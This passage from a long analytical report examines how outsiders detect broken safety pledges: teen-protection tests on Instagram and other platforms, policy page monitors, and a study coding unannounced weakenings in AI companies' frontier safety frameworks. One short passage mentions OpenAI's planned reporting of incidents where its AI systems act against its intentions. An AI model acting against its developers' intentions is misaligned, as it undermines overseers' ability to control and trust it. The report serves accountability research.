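Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares. OpenAI had required departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. If they broke the agreement or acknowledged that it existed, OpenAI could take back equity they had already earned. Such a clause lowers p in the earlier cost comparison. After Vox reported the terms in May 2024, Altman said he had not known about the equity provision and that OpenAI had never enforced it. The company then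 released former staff from the agreements.

More people spoke openly after that. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit that April, told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the long-term risks of AI had left. Fortune (2025) reported that a former colleague, Steven Adler, spotted a cut to the testing requirements in OpenAI's safety framework. The framework was public, and Adler contributed by knowing what to look for in it.

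Relying on insiders distorts the evidence in two ways. Staff who leave in anger are more likely to talk, so outsiders hear most about promises that failed amid departures, which makes departures look like a more important cause than they are. Insiders also see only part of a company. Kahn's sources published no budget figures and disagreed about when the shortages began, but they agreed on the main point, and OpenAI did not respond with its own figures.

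In September 2026 OpenAI said it would publish a framework "in the coming weeks" for reporting incidents in which its AI systems act against its intentions during training, testing or use, according to Fortune (2026). Tyler Johnston, the founder of The Midas Project, objected that voluntary disclosure has its limits and that the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover such incidents. Outsiders can easily check whether OpenAI publishes the framework, but it is much harder for them to check whether it then reports every incident, because they would first have to know that an incident had happened.

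## Tests of whether advertised safety features still exist

A case report begins when somebody notices that a safeguard is gone. Testers can avoid much of this detection bias by trying every feature listed in a company's own announcements, including those nobody has complained about. They record which features work as well as which don't, so they can calculate the share that has failed. Researchers did this for Instagram's teen protections in 2025 and for four platforms in 2026.

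### The test-account method

The tests behind *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises*, which Fairplay and its partners published in September 2025, followed six steps:

1. The testers listed every safety feature that Meta had announced for Instagram, using a Meta web page with 53 entries. They left out four that mainly concerned privacy or choosing what to see, and two that they could have tested only by uploading harmful material. That left 47.
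2. They created accounts for teenagers, for supervising parents, and for adults or teenagers who might target a child. The teenagers' accounts kept all the default settings, as if a parent had just handed over a new phone. The testers used them straight away and again after two weeks.
3. For each feature they wrote a scenario, which specified who would act, what should set the feature off and what should happen next. Some scenarios copied ordinary use, while in others a teenager or a stranger tried to get around a restriction.
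4. They ran the scenarios on iPhones with the latest version of Instagram and recorded the screen.
5. They compared the results with Meta's description and gave each feature a colour. Red meant that the feature had gone, or that someone could evade it by accident or with less than three minutes' effort. Yellow meant that it worked but had a serious limitation, such as being off by default. A green feature had to work, be on by default and prevent harm rather than just reduce it.
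6. A second team repeated the tests. Arturo Béjar, who led Facebook's engineering work on safety until 2015 and later became a whistleblower, ran the first round in March 2025. Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research project at New York University and Northeastern University, ran the second in June and July with new accounts.

The second team worked with Béjar, so its repeat of the tests was not fully independent, but it did find changes. In March, an adult could start a private chat with a teenager by commenting on the teenager's Instagram story, even if the teenager did not follow them. Meta had announced four years earlier that it would block such chats. By the second round, Meta had blocked this way of starting them, though the testers saw no warnings on the conversations they had already started.

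### How many of Instagram's tools had gone

| What the tools were for | Tested | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted contact and bullying | 24 | 5 | 6 | 13 |
| Sensitive content | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Time spent on the app | 7 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Age checks and Teen Accounts | 8 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 47 | 8 | 9 | 30 |

Most of the 30 red tools still existed but did little. Fairplay counts 20 that people could easily evade, and nine that the testers could not trigger and that "appear to have been discontinued". It does not account for the remaining tool.

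The testers' notes on individual tools suggest which nine these were. They describe three as removed or apparently removed. One is the Take a Break reminder, and the other two let people anonymously report a user who seemed to be at risk, either on an ordinary account (announced in 2016) or during a live video (2017). Six others never appeared during the tests:

- warnings before someone posts a hurtful comment (2019)
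- safety notices in teenagers' chats with adults (2021)
- the Hidden Words filter for offensive message requests (2021)
- nudges to be kind in message requests (2022)
- nudges to change topic after looking at similar posts for a long time (2022)
- the nighttime nudges (2024)

The two anonymous reporting tools are the most convincing cases of removal, because a reporting option is either in the menu or not. Meta's page still listed both, with no note that they were gone. The tests don't show when Meta removed the tools, and Meta may have merged them into its ordinary reporting system. To show that a company dropped a feature quietly, an investigator has to search for a notice of the removal as well as test the app.

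The colour ratings understate how often Meta did what it had said it would. The testers noted that ten tools worked as described and that an eleventh, blocking, worked, but they rated only eight green. For example, Meta kept its promise to let users hide individual comments, but the testers reasonably objected to the design because victims would already have read the insult by the time they hid it.

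Some of the 47 entries overlap. One was the launch of Teen Accounts in the European Union, which added no new feature. The testers cited the same loophole for adults' messages against two entries, the 2021 restriction and the stricter 2024 settings. The 64% rated red is therefore a share of Meta's announcements, and the share of separate protections that failed could be higher or lower.

### Missing, broken and buried

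The second report, *Broken, Buried, or Missing*, came out on 29 June 2026. Its researchers, led by Laura Edelson of Northeastern, belong to the Cybersafety Research Center, which the same two universities run. They spent seven months testing features on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, according to i24NEWS's *Can you actually keep your kids safe online?* To pass, a feature had to work as described and a child had to be realistically able to use it, the researchers explain in a notice that the Social Science Research Council posted under the report's title.

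The researchers called a feature missing if they could not trigger it even by following the company's instructions. They called it broken if it existed but failed to prevent the harm or was trivially easy to get around. They called it buried if it was under so many layers of settings, or so hard to set up, that an average child would not manage to use it.

Of the 86 features, 35 passed and 51 failed, according to Northeastern Global News' *Most social media child safety features fail the test, Northeastern research finds*. Among the failures, nine were missing, 34 were broken (12 of these were also buried) and eight were only buried. Features that existed but did not protect anyone were therefore far more common than missing ones. On Snapchat, an adult test account could find a child's account and send it messages. After a teenager's account searched TikTok for material on eating disorders,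 the app suggested a search about pretending to eat.

| Platform | Features tested | Failure rate in Duffy's report | Failures this implies | Failures in Northeastern's graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapchat | 11 | 73% | 8 | 8 |
| Instagram | 29 | 66% | 19 | 20 |
| YouTube | 22 | 55% | 12 | 10 |
| TikTok | 24 | 50% | 12 | 12 |
| All four | 86 | 59% (calculated from the totals) | 51 | 50 |

The two sets of figures disagree on Instagram and YouTube. The percentages in Duffy's *More than half of social media child safety features aren't working* (2026) are probably right, because they match the total of 51 and fit Engadget's *Half of social media child safety features don't work, report claims*, which puts every platform's failure rate at 50% or more. Snapchat's rate is based on only 11 features, so one different verdict would change it by nine percentage points.

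### Why a missing feature may still exist

In March 2025, Béjar could not get Instagram to show its warnings about offensive captions, but in July they appeared. If the testing had stopped in March, the warnings would have looked like another discontinued tool. Meta may have repaired them before July, or the March tests may not have met some condition for showing them.

The 2026 team had similar trouble with a prompt that asks people to reconsider a hurtful comment. They posted bullying comments between two teenagers' accounts, and no prompt appeared. Instagram told Duffy that the prompt isn't designed to appear when the two users follow each other. If so, the feature exists but does nothing about bullying between classmates who follow each other. Repeating the test with accounts that don't follow each other would show whether Instagram's explanation is right. The 2025 testers had also failed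 to trigger comment warnings, even with an insult that Meta's announcement had used as an example.

The testers also counted warning screens for sensitive posts as missing. Meta replied that the test accounts may never have been shown a post sensitive enough to need one. The testers can't easily rule that out, because they don't know how Meta's software classified the posts they saw.

Companies also try out features on some users before others. Suppose an app shows a prompt to half of its accounts, chosen at random. A single test account would have a 50% chance of missing the prompt, but the chance that five accounts would all miss it is only about 3%. Adding accounts doesn't help if the prompt appears only when a hidden condition is met, since all five may fail to meet it.

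Testers cannot always tell whether a safety feature is missing or broken. When testers sent abusive messages in 2025, Meta's Hidden Words filter let them through. The notes describe the tool as not triggering, while the main text calls it ineffective. The testers would have seen the same result whether Meta had switched the filter off or given it too short a list of banned words.

Six of the nine tools that seemed to be discontinued in 2025 were reminders or warnings that should pop up in a particular situation. Pop-ups may be easy for a company to drop because users will not miss a message that never appears. But they are also the hardest kind of feature for testers to trigger, so testers will wrongly count more of them as gone. The company's records of how often it showed each prompt would settle which ones were actually dropped, but outsiders do not have them.

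### Safe defaults held up best

The features that passed in 2026 tended to protect children automatically. Instagram made teenagers' accounts private by default. TikTok put children who gave an age under 13 into a version of the app where they could watch videos but not search, comment or send messages. Edelson told Northeastern Global News that making the default the safest option "works very well", and that removing a risky service altogether also works for the youngest users.

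Features that had to detect a problem and respond to it did much worse. Every safeguard against bullying and other harmful behaviour between users failed on all four platforms. Only a third of the tools against compulsive use passed, and on three platforms users could snooze the reminder to take a break and keep scrolling. Many filters relied on a list of banned words, so a misspelling could get past them. When a tester began typing "eating disorder" into Instagram's search bar, the app suggested misspelled versions. However, the researchers rated YouTube's limits on search results a success.

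The scoring somewhat favoured defaults, because a feature had to be already on or easy to switch on. But this doesn't explain why 34 features were broken. Defaults are also easier to check. Anyone can open a new teenager's account and see whether it is private, so a company that dropped the setting would probably be caught within days. The chance that somebody notices (p in the earlier cost comparison) is high for a default and low for a warning that appears only in rare situations.

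In a summary of research on child safety online, LSE reports that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat have shifted from protective defaults to tools that users have to operate themselves, such as parental controls. This reverses a trend found in earlier research.

### Two Instagram results that do not make a trend

Testers rated 64% of Instagram's tools red in 2025, and 66% of its features failed in 2026. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the 2025 list had 47 entries, including parental controls, while the 2026 team tested 29 features and left parental controls out.

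The standards for failure differed too. In 2025, a tool that worked but was off by default could get a yellow rating. In 2026, a working feature failed if it was hard to find. Counting only red ratings as failures suggests little change between the two years, but counting yellow ratings as well raises the 2025 failure rate to 83% and suggests that Instagram had improved a good deal by 2026.

Finding a trend would require testing the same features in the same way at both dates. The two rounds of tests in 2025 came closer to this, and they showed that Meta had closed one loophole and that the caption warnings had started to work. Nobody has published such a comparison for the full list across both years.

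### The companies' replies and the testers' interests

Meta rejected both reports. In 2025 it told The Independent that teenagers in Teen Accounts saw less sensitive material, received fewer unwanted approaches and used the app less at night. In 2026 it called the second report "fundamentally flawed" and said the researchers had misrepresented its features or given no evidence that they were broken. Meta's claims about teenagers' average experience do not show whether a particular tool still exists. They could be true even if nine tools had disappeared, since a few strong defaults might produce most of the improvement.

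Meta promised in 2021 to stop adults from starting private messages with teenagers who did not follow them. The 2026 team confirmed that the block worked, but called it "compromised" because an adult could reply without restriction once a teenager had written first. Meta answered that a teenager who writes to an adult wants to connect. Many parents would agree with the researchers about the risk, but Meta had promised only to stop adults from making the first contact.

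TikTok said that an internal review had confirmed its features were "working as intended", and offered to help the researchers understand the app. Outsiders could weigh that review against the tests only if TikTok published it. YouTube said that 84% of parents who had used its supervised accounts reported that the tools gave them confidence. This does not address the findings, since the researchers had not tested parental controls, and a parent's confidence is poor evidence that a tool works. The researchers had marked down YouTube's screen of support resources because a child could click past it. YouTube answered this directly, saying that a teenager who did so would still see only videos rated safe for their age.

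Snapchat objected that the researchers had deliberately bypassed its protections in ways typical users would not. This is a fair point about how often children come to harm, which neither report measured, but it is a weaker defence of a barrier against predators, because predators will try to bypass it.

The testers had an interest in the results. Fairplay's partners on the 2025 report included the Molly Rose Foundation and Parents for Safe Online Spaces, both founded, according to Daily Sabah, by parents who say their children died as a result of bullying and self-harm content on Meta's platforms. The report calls for new laws in the United States and Britain, and a long list of failures strengthens the case for them. Cybersecurity for Democracy said it did not help write those passages and does not endorse legislation.

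The Heat Initiative, which had pressed Apple over its cancelled image scanning, supported both reports. Edelson, who led the 2026 study, had also overseen a review of the 2025 findings, so the two reports are not fully independent. The testers recorded their screens, and Fairplay published its rubric and test questions so that others could repeat the work, which gives some protection against bias. Bias is more likely to affect a judgement that a tool is "ineffective" than a finding that a menu option has been removed.

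Béjar said in Fairplay's press release that most of Instagram's safety tools were "either ineffective, unmaintained, quietly changed, or removed." The tests provide good evidence that tools were ineffective, but only a handful of cases in which they were quietly changed or removed. One is the setting for hiding view counts, which Meta changed without an announcement.

### Announcements that are hard to test

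A tester can only check a feature against what the company said it would do. *Analyzing Social Media Claims regarding Youth Online Safety Features* (2025), by Tobias Lauinger, Damon McCoy, Pamela Wisniewski and others, examined 352 press releases and safety blog posts that YouTube, TikTok, Meta and Snapchat published between 2019 and 2024. The researchers identified three faults in how the companies communicated, including a gap between the features they announced and those that were available.

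The Instagram tests show how vague wording makes a promise hard to test. Meta announced in 2021 that it would stop "potentially suspicious" accounts from finding and following teenagers. The testers' adult account found teenagers easily, but it may not have done anything Meta's software treats as suspicious. Meta also said it would nudge teenagers who kept looking at the same type of content. A tester who gets no nudge after 45 minutes cannot tell whether the feature is gone or Instagram had sorted the posts into several types.

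The nighttime nudge was easier to test because Meta gave a figure of ten minutes, though it did not say which hours counted as "late at night". If Meta had stated the hours, which accounts qualified and any exceptions, failing to see a nudge would have been much stronger evidence that the feature was missing. The exception for users who follow each other shows how much one undisclosed detail can matter, because Meta told a reporter about it only after the researchers had marked the feature as missing.

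Meta's page makes testing even harder because it lists press releases rather than current tools. If Meta also marked which tools were still active, testers could check a current claim instead of an announcement that may be eight years old.

When a law requires a feature, testers can check it against the law instead of the company's wording. The Children's Advocacy Institute's *Child Cruelty By Design* (2025) tested the tools for reporting abuse on Instagram, Facebook, Snapchat and TikTok by using them. California requires platforms to provide a "reasonably accessible" way to report child sexual abuse material and a "prominent" way to report cyberbullying. Those terms are also open to interpretation, but a company can't change them by editing its website.

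## Comparisons of successive versions of AI safety policies

An AI company can rewrite its own safety framework at any time, and its website then shows only the new wording. Anyone who wants to hold the company to the old wording needs a saved copy. Outsiders learned of Apple's deletion because the Internet Archive happened to have saved the page a few days earlier. Page monitors reduce this reliance on luck by saving copies on a schedule.

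### How page monitors work

Open Terms Archive's *Main concepts* explains how one free, open-source system follows the terms and policies of online services:

1. The software fetches each page several times a day and saves a snapshot.
2. It picks out the part of the page that contains the policy and leaves out menus, footers and cookie banners.
3. It strips out adverts and anything else that changes constantly, such as tracking codes in links. Without this step, it would report a change almost every time it looked.
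4. It compares the remaining text with the last version and records a new version if they differ.

Open Terms Archive has checked 56 documents from 12 generative-AI services twice a day since 11 November 2025. It keeps the raw snapshots, so if the text-extraction settings were wrong, volunteers can correct them and extract the text again. It can also import older copies from collections such as the Internet Archive.

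A file hash is a quicker way to test whether a document has changed. It is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file's contents. Changing a single comma gives a different hash, and two files with different hashes can't be identical, even if they have the same name. The hash doesn't show what changed, so a program has to compare the texts and mark the differences, and a person then has to judge whether they matter.

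Zhu stored every framework file with its hash, including the nine that companies had replaced under an unchanged address or version label. Most of the edits were trivial. Google DeepMind, for example, had corrected the spelling of a contributor's surname. But by late March 2025 Meta had replaced version 1.1 of its framework with another file labelled 1.1 that covered fewer models. The first file applied to models that would "match or" exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones, and Meta deleted "match or". It also changed the conditions under which it would decide to withhold a model.

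The Midas Project, which reported that Anthropic's White House commitments had disappeared, runs a monitor called Watchtower that logs edits to AI companies' policies. The group writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that it also tracks violations, and that commitments tend to give way when they conflict with releasing a model. In March 2026, Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab (2026) announced a similar archive, the Transparency Hub, where users can compare policies over time and between platforms.

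A page monitor can detect an edit, but not whether the company informed anyone. Open Terms Archive's *Toward a framework for classifying platform policy update disclosures* (2026) therefore compared 14 policy changes at YouTube, Facebook, LinkedIn and TikTok, mostly from late 2025, with the companies' emails, in-app messages and press releases. Facebook used all three to tell people two months ahead that it would use their conversations with its AI to personalise adverts. YouTube gave no notice when it removed colloidal silver, a liquid sold as a health remedy, from its list of harmful substances. Half of the 14 changes came without advance notice, but the researchers chose them to illustrate different kinds of notice, so the proportion isn't an estimate of how often platforms stay silent.

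### How Zhu measured silent changes

To avoid detection bias, Zhu collected every public version he could retrieve of twelve AI developers' frameworks, along with what each company had published about its revisions. Seven of the developers had issued more than one labelled version, which gave 19 pairs of consecutive versions. The main analysis covers twelve of these pairs and 710 commitments. For eight of these twelve, the company had published some account of what changed, and the other four were revisions by xAI, which had published none.

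The coding had four steps:

1. List every commitment in the older version, from "must" down to "may", and look for its counterpart in the newer one.
2. Record whether the company kept, strengthened, weakened or removed the commitment, or moved it to a companion document or a section of recommendations. Then list any commitments that are new. A commitment that became stronger in one respect and weaker in another counts as weakened.
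3. Decide whether each change is material, using the six tests described at the start, such as whether the scope or the strength of the obligation changed.
4. Check the company's own account and mark the change as announced, partially announced or silent. An account that names only the group a commitment belongs to, without saying how it changed, counts as a partial announcement.

Microsoft's framework contains a typical partial announcement. The company had promised to discuss improvements to the framework every six months, and changed this to at least every twelve. It wrote in its changelog that it was "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", without saying that the interval had doubled.

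Let M be the number of material changes in a revision, P the number that the company partially announced, and S the number on which it was silent. The two versions of the silent revision rate are:

- strict rate = (S + P) / M
- lenient rate = S / M

The strict rate treats a partial announcement as silence, while the lenient rate gives the company credit for pointing to roughly the right place.

Zhu tested the method on Anthropic's small revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy from version 3.0 to 3.1 in April 2026. The comparison covered 61 commitments. Anthropic had weakened four and added one, so M was 5. Its redline marked all five changes, so the strict and lenient rates were both zero. Zhu then recalculated the rates using only Anthropic's written summaries. These identified three of the changes and mentioned a fourth, about how the company uses internal feedback on its risk assessments,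 without giving its direction. They omitted the fifth, which affected when a risk assessment has to cover a model that only Anthropic's staff can use. The strict rate was therefore (1 + 1) / 5, or 40%, and the lenient rate was 1 / 5, or 20%.

On its version-history page, Anthropic described two clarifications in this revision and said neither significantly changed the policy's substance. This doesn't necessarily contradict the coding, which counts any change in how a commitment binds as material, however small. Even the redline took some work to interpret, because six of its 15 marked passages were purely editorial and Anthropic published nothing that showed whether two of the five material changes strengthened or weakened a commitment.

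### What the study found

| Revision | Company's account | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Existing commitments loosened, as a share of those changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | List | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | Prose | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | List | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | Prose | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
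| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | List | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | List | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | List | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | Prose | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |
| All eight | | 392 | 64% | 30% | 78% |

Companies clearly announced only 140 of the 392 material changes. They partially announced 134 and said nothing about 118.

Across all twelve pairs, including xAI's, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them elsewhere. Zhu's calculation excludes 173 new commitments, a third of which came from Meta's 2026 revision. If the new commitments are counted as improvements, the share falls to about 48% of all material changes. These counts don't measure whether the new commitments made up for the changes to existing ones, since a new reporting procedure and a deleted pause commitment each count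 once.

Long explanations were not always complete. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 was more than 14,000 words long, but readers could not have learned of two-thirds of the material changes from it. Companies that listed more separate items tended to have lower strict rates (a rank correlation of −0.58), while the correlation with word count was weaker (−0.24). These correlations are rough because they are based on only eight revisions. The difference between prose accounts (70%) and lists (61%) could easily be due to chance.

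### Decoupling or structural secrecy

On the strict measure, companies were silent about 70% of the weakened, removed or relocated commitments and 52% of the strengthened ones. The difference was in the same direction in seven of the eight revisions, though some of them had only two or four strengthened commitments. Zhu reads this pattern as a sign of decoupling, but thinks structural secrecy fits the partial announcements. People who write changelogs may describe a revision by theme, as they understood it, and overlook the individual promises that changed under each theme.

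The evidence for decoupling is weaker on the lenient measure. Companies were silent about 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings, a difference well within chance. The overall gap comes from partial announcements, which named the subject of a change without saying whether the promise had become weaker or stronger. These covered 37% of weakenings and 22% of strengthenings. This pattern looks more like tactful wording than concealment, though the effect on a reader who relies on the summary may be much the same.

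### How far to trust the figures

Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, coded the documents first, and other runs and versions of Claude checked the coding. Zhu, who had also written the rules and formed the hypothesis, then settled the disputed cases. No other person coded the documents independently. Anthropic itself made 165 of the 392 changes in the table. Zhu published all the texts, codes and reasons, so anyone can repeat the work with human coders.

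As a check, two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments. Their agreement with Zhu is given as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. They agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material (0.94 and 1.00), but much less on whether the company had announced a change (0.59 and 0.60). The lower scores fall short of 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Nearly all of the disagreements about announcements were over whether a change was announced or only partially announced. The evidence for decoupling depends on this distinction, so it is weaker than the gap between 70% and 52% suggests.

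The lenient rate fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The finding that companies fail to clearly announce most material changes is therefore more reliable than any figure for how many they leave out entirely.

The share of changes classed as silent also depends on how the coder divides up a document. Suppose a company changes three commitments in one section, and its changelog clearly identifies only one of them. Two of the three changes are silent if each is counted separately. If the section is counted as one unit, and one announced change is enough to class the whole section as announced, none are silent. When Zhu counted by section in this way, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

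Any changelog leaves some things out because it is a summary. Nobody has calculated the same rate for other kinds of corporate policy, so it is unclear whether 64% is unusually high.

### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. It organised those safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels, with stricter protections for more capable models. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic promises to delay development only if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, or if all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. The new version kept the protections already in place but turned many of the stricter safeguards for future models into recommendations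 for the whole industry.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement:

- **Unclear thresholds:** Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But passing them did not show that the risk was high either, and by the time slower laboratory studies had finished, more powerful models were available.
- **Slow government action:** Anthropic had hoped that its thresholds would prompt governments and other companies to act together. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* that the company had hoped for a treaty or legislation, but "that hasn't materialized as of yet".
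- **Safeguards that one company can't provide:** The research organisation RAND had concluded that security strong enough to stop the most capable states was not currently possible and would probably need government help.

These reasons rest on the argument that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. In the new policy, Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen". It therefore gave up the promise because of a disadvantage it expected, before a pause had become necessary.

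Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, called the change "a strategic announcement to show that they're open for business". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* described it as part of a trend in which companies weaken their commitments as the profits at stake grow. It added that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind now had a robust commitment against releasing AI that the company itself judged highly dangerous. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), reviewers for the AI Safety Index, which grades AI companies, made a similar complaint that July, which also covered Meta.

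GovAI's researchers worried that Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They argued that an actual pause would have been a believable warning because it was costly, and that a report admitting high risk would not have the same effect. They also feared that other companies would loosen their own promises without adding anything in return. After studying the new policy more closely, they came to view it more favourably, partly because Anthropic had added regular risk reports and public safety goals. They also thought it better for Anthropic to withdraw a promise honestly than to leave in place one it would not have kept.

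They also pointed out that the old promise had never been absolute. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a catastrophe. The 2024 version extended this exception to any rival about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic did not mention the broader exception in that version's changelog.

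Anthropic had also reworded the pause itself in 2024. Under the new wording, if Anthropic could not immediately put the required safeguards in place, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk", and its chief executive could approve temporary measures. Zhu counts this as a silent weakening, since Anthropic wrote in the changelog that it was maintaining its commitment. The company has a reasonable defence, because the temporary measures had to provide the same level of assurance, and the policy still required a pause in training in some circumstances. Even so, someone who relied on the company's announcements would have dated the first loosening of the pause to February 2026, about 16 months after it happened.

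### What Anthropic left out of the announcement

Anthropic openly announced that it was dropping the pause commitment, but it described many other removals only collectively, saying that it was adopting "more realistic unilateral commitments". Zhu counted this phrase as notice that the company had removed its promise to delete a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) if it could not secure them. Few readers would have guessed that from the announcement, so Zhu's coding was generous to Anthropic in this respect.

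By Zhu's count, Anthropic announced 28 of the 86 material changes, partially announced 31 and did not mention 27. One of the unmentioned changes removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic also dropped the rule that a fourfold increase in effective computing power would trigger a full assessment. It announced a new schedule for risk reports but did not say that it had removed the old trigger. GovAI noticed that radiological and nuclear risks had also disappeared from the policy, which gave no explanation.

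In the same policy, Anthropic promises to record the differences from the previous version in its changelog. The two-sentence entry for version 3.0 calls the update a comprehensive rewrite and links to the announcement. Zhu's paper states in one place that Anthropic has published a redline for every revision since version 2.2, but elsewhere that the company did not redline version 3.0. Anthropic's version-history page supports the second statement, since it has redlines for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 but none for 3.0, the revision that changed the most.

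### The promise to define the next safety level

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to define each safety level before it reached the one below. It would define level 4, for example, by the time it had a level 3 model. The definition would include tests to give early warning of the more dangerous capabilities. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections in May 2025, a freelance journalist pointed out that it had not defined level 4 in this way. The company replied that its current policy set capability thresholds for level 4, but it had not published the warning tests.

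Anthropic had ended the promise two months earlier. In the March 2025 entry of the changelog at the back of its policy, Anthropic wrote that it had "decided not to maintain" the commitment because dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels. It would instead reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. On the web page that summarises each revision, Anthropic mentioned the new commitment but not the one it replaced. It therefore disclosed the change clearly in the policy itself, but someone who read only the web page would not have learned that a promise had ended.

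Anthropic announced a different weakening much more clearly that spring. On 14 May, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, the company narrowed the range of attackers that its level 3 security had to withstand. The new version excluded sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with the skill to steal a model. The previous version had excluded only those working for a state with especially advanced abilities. The company stated the change on the web page, explained it in the changelog and published a redline. The timing raised suspicion that Anthropic had lowered the standard so that its new model could meet it, and critics could make that argument within days because the company had shown exactly what it had changed.

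### OpenAI and fine-tuned models

OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, with a twelve-item changelog. The company openly disclosed several changes that drew criticism. It would no longer test models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people, and would instead address that risk through its terms of service and by monitoring use. It also said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that some critics saw that clause as the start of a race to the bottom. A safety researcher outside OpenAI defended the change on persuasion, arguing that the danger was vaguer than a weapons risk and hard to measure before release.

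Steven Adler noticed a change in a footnote about models that OpenAI makes by modifying an existing one, for example by fine-tuning it (training it further on a narrower set of data). If the original model was below the "High" danger threshold, the modified one would ordinarily need no additional safety measures. Zhu confirms that none of the twelve items in the changelog mentioned this change. Adler wrote that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he also said he was glad it had updated the framework.

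OpenAI could argue that a small modification is unlikely to make a safe model dangerous, and that testing every variant would waste effort. That is plausible for a model far below the threshold, but less so for one just under it, because further training can add abilities the original lacked. Announcing the change would have let outsiders debate which variants need testing.

OpenAI also dropped a commitment to keep giving governments and outside researchers access to its models for testing. The revised policy keeps only a clause that lets the company choose whether to use outside evaluators. The changelog's twelve items made the revision easier to follow than most, but they left out two changes that reduced outside or additional checks on OpenAI's models, including this one.

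### Changes at Google DeepMind and xAI

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%. Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks during the study. The researchers compared the old and new texts and found that some revisions made commitments weaker or less specific without a clear justification.

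Google DeepMind's earlier framework set a threshold for models that could speed up AI research, or had done so, to the point where progress was "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". The September 2025 version refers only to "historical rates" and applies only once a model has been used in this way. The "2x" was only an example, but the years gave outsiders a fixed baseline to measure against. As Zhu notes, the company announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. The new version also replaces a promise that the company "will" update its safety arguments through adversarial testing with a statement that it "may" update them if it considers this necessary, and no longer names the three internal councils that oversaw decisions.

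The company's next revision, in April 2026, strengthened ten existing commitments and loosened six. Its changelog clearly identified eight of the strengthened commitments and none of the loosened ones. This is the largest such gap of any revision in the study, though it is based on only 16 changes.

xAI has published no account of any of its four revisions, so a reader has to compare the documents to find even an improvement. In February 2025 it committed to having outsiders test its safeguards. In August it replaced this with a statement that it "may" give qualified outside testers or government agencies unredacted versions of its publications. In June 2026 it dropped its one numerical condition for releasing a model, that the model be dishonest in less than half of cases on a particular test, and substituted general criteria for acceptable risk.

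Comparing texts can show that a company has loosened a promise, but Stelling and colleagues warn that it can't show that the company has changed what it does. A company may improve its internal procedures while simplifying the public document, or may have learned that the original promise was badly designed. Without a list of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell whether the company has sensibly corrected a promise or backed away from it.

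A company can also depart from its policy before changing the text. xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, although its framework at the time included a promise to share test results. Stelling and colleagues add that Grok 4 exceeded the thresholds for cyberattack capabilities in xAI's draft framework. The company removed those thresholds from the final version the following month. Because they had appeared only in a draft, it isn't clear that xAI considered itself bound by them. But someone who monitored only the wording would have seen no change until August, when the model had been in use for weeks.

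## Counts of what became of pledges across many companies

To count what became of pledges, researchers start with a full list and find out what happened to each one, whether or not anybody complained. This avoids much of the detection bias in case reports. The fullest such count covers corporate climate targets. Researchers have also followed companies that announced share buybacks and scored AI companies on whole sets of safety pledges.

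### How an emissions target "disappears"

Every year CDP, formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project, asks companies whether they have a target for cutting emissions, when it ends and how much of it they have completed. Jiang and colleagues studied the main targets that ended in 2020, ran for more than three years and covered over 80% of the emissions from a firm's own operations or from the energy it bought. The average target was a cut of about 24%. The 1,041 firms in the study together emitted 2.5 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2020, about 5% of the world's total.

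The researchers classified each target by the firm's last report on it:

- **Achieved:** the firm reported that it had completed the target.
- **Failed:** the firm was still reporting on the target in 2021 and had not completed it.
- **Disappeared:** the firm's last report on the target came before 2021, and the target was still incomplete.

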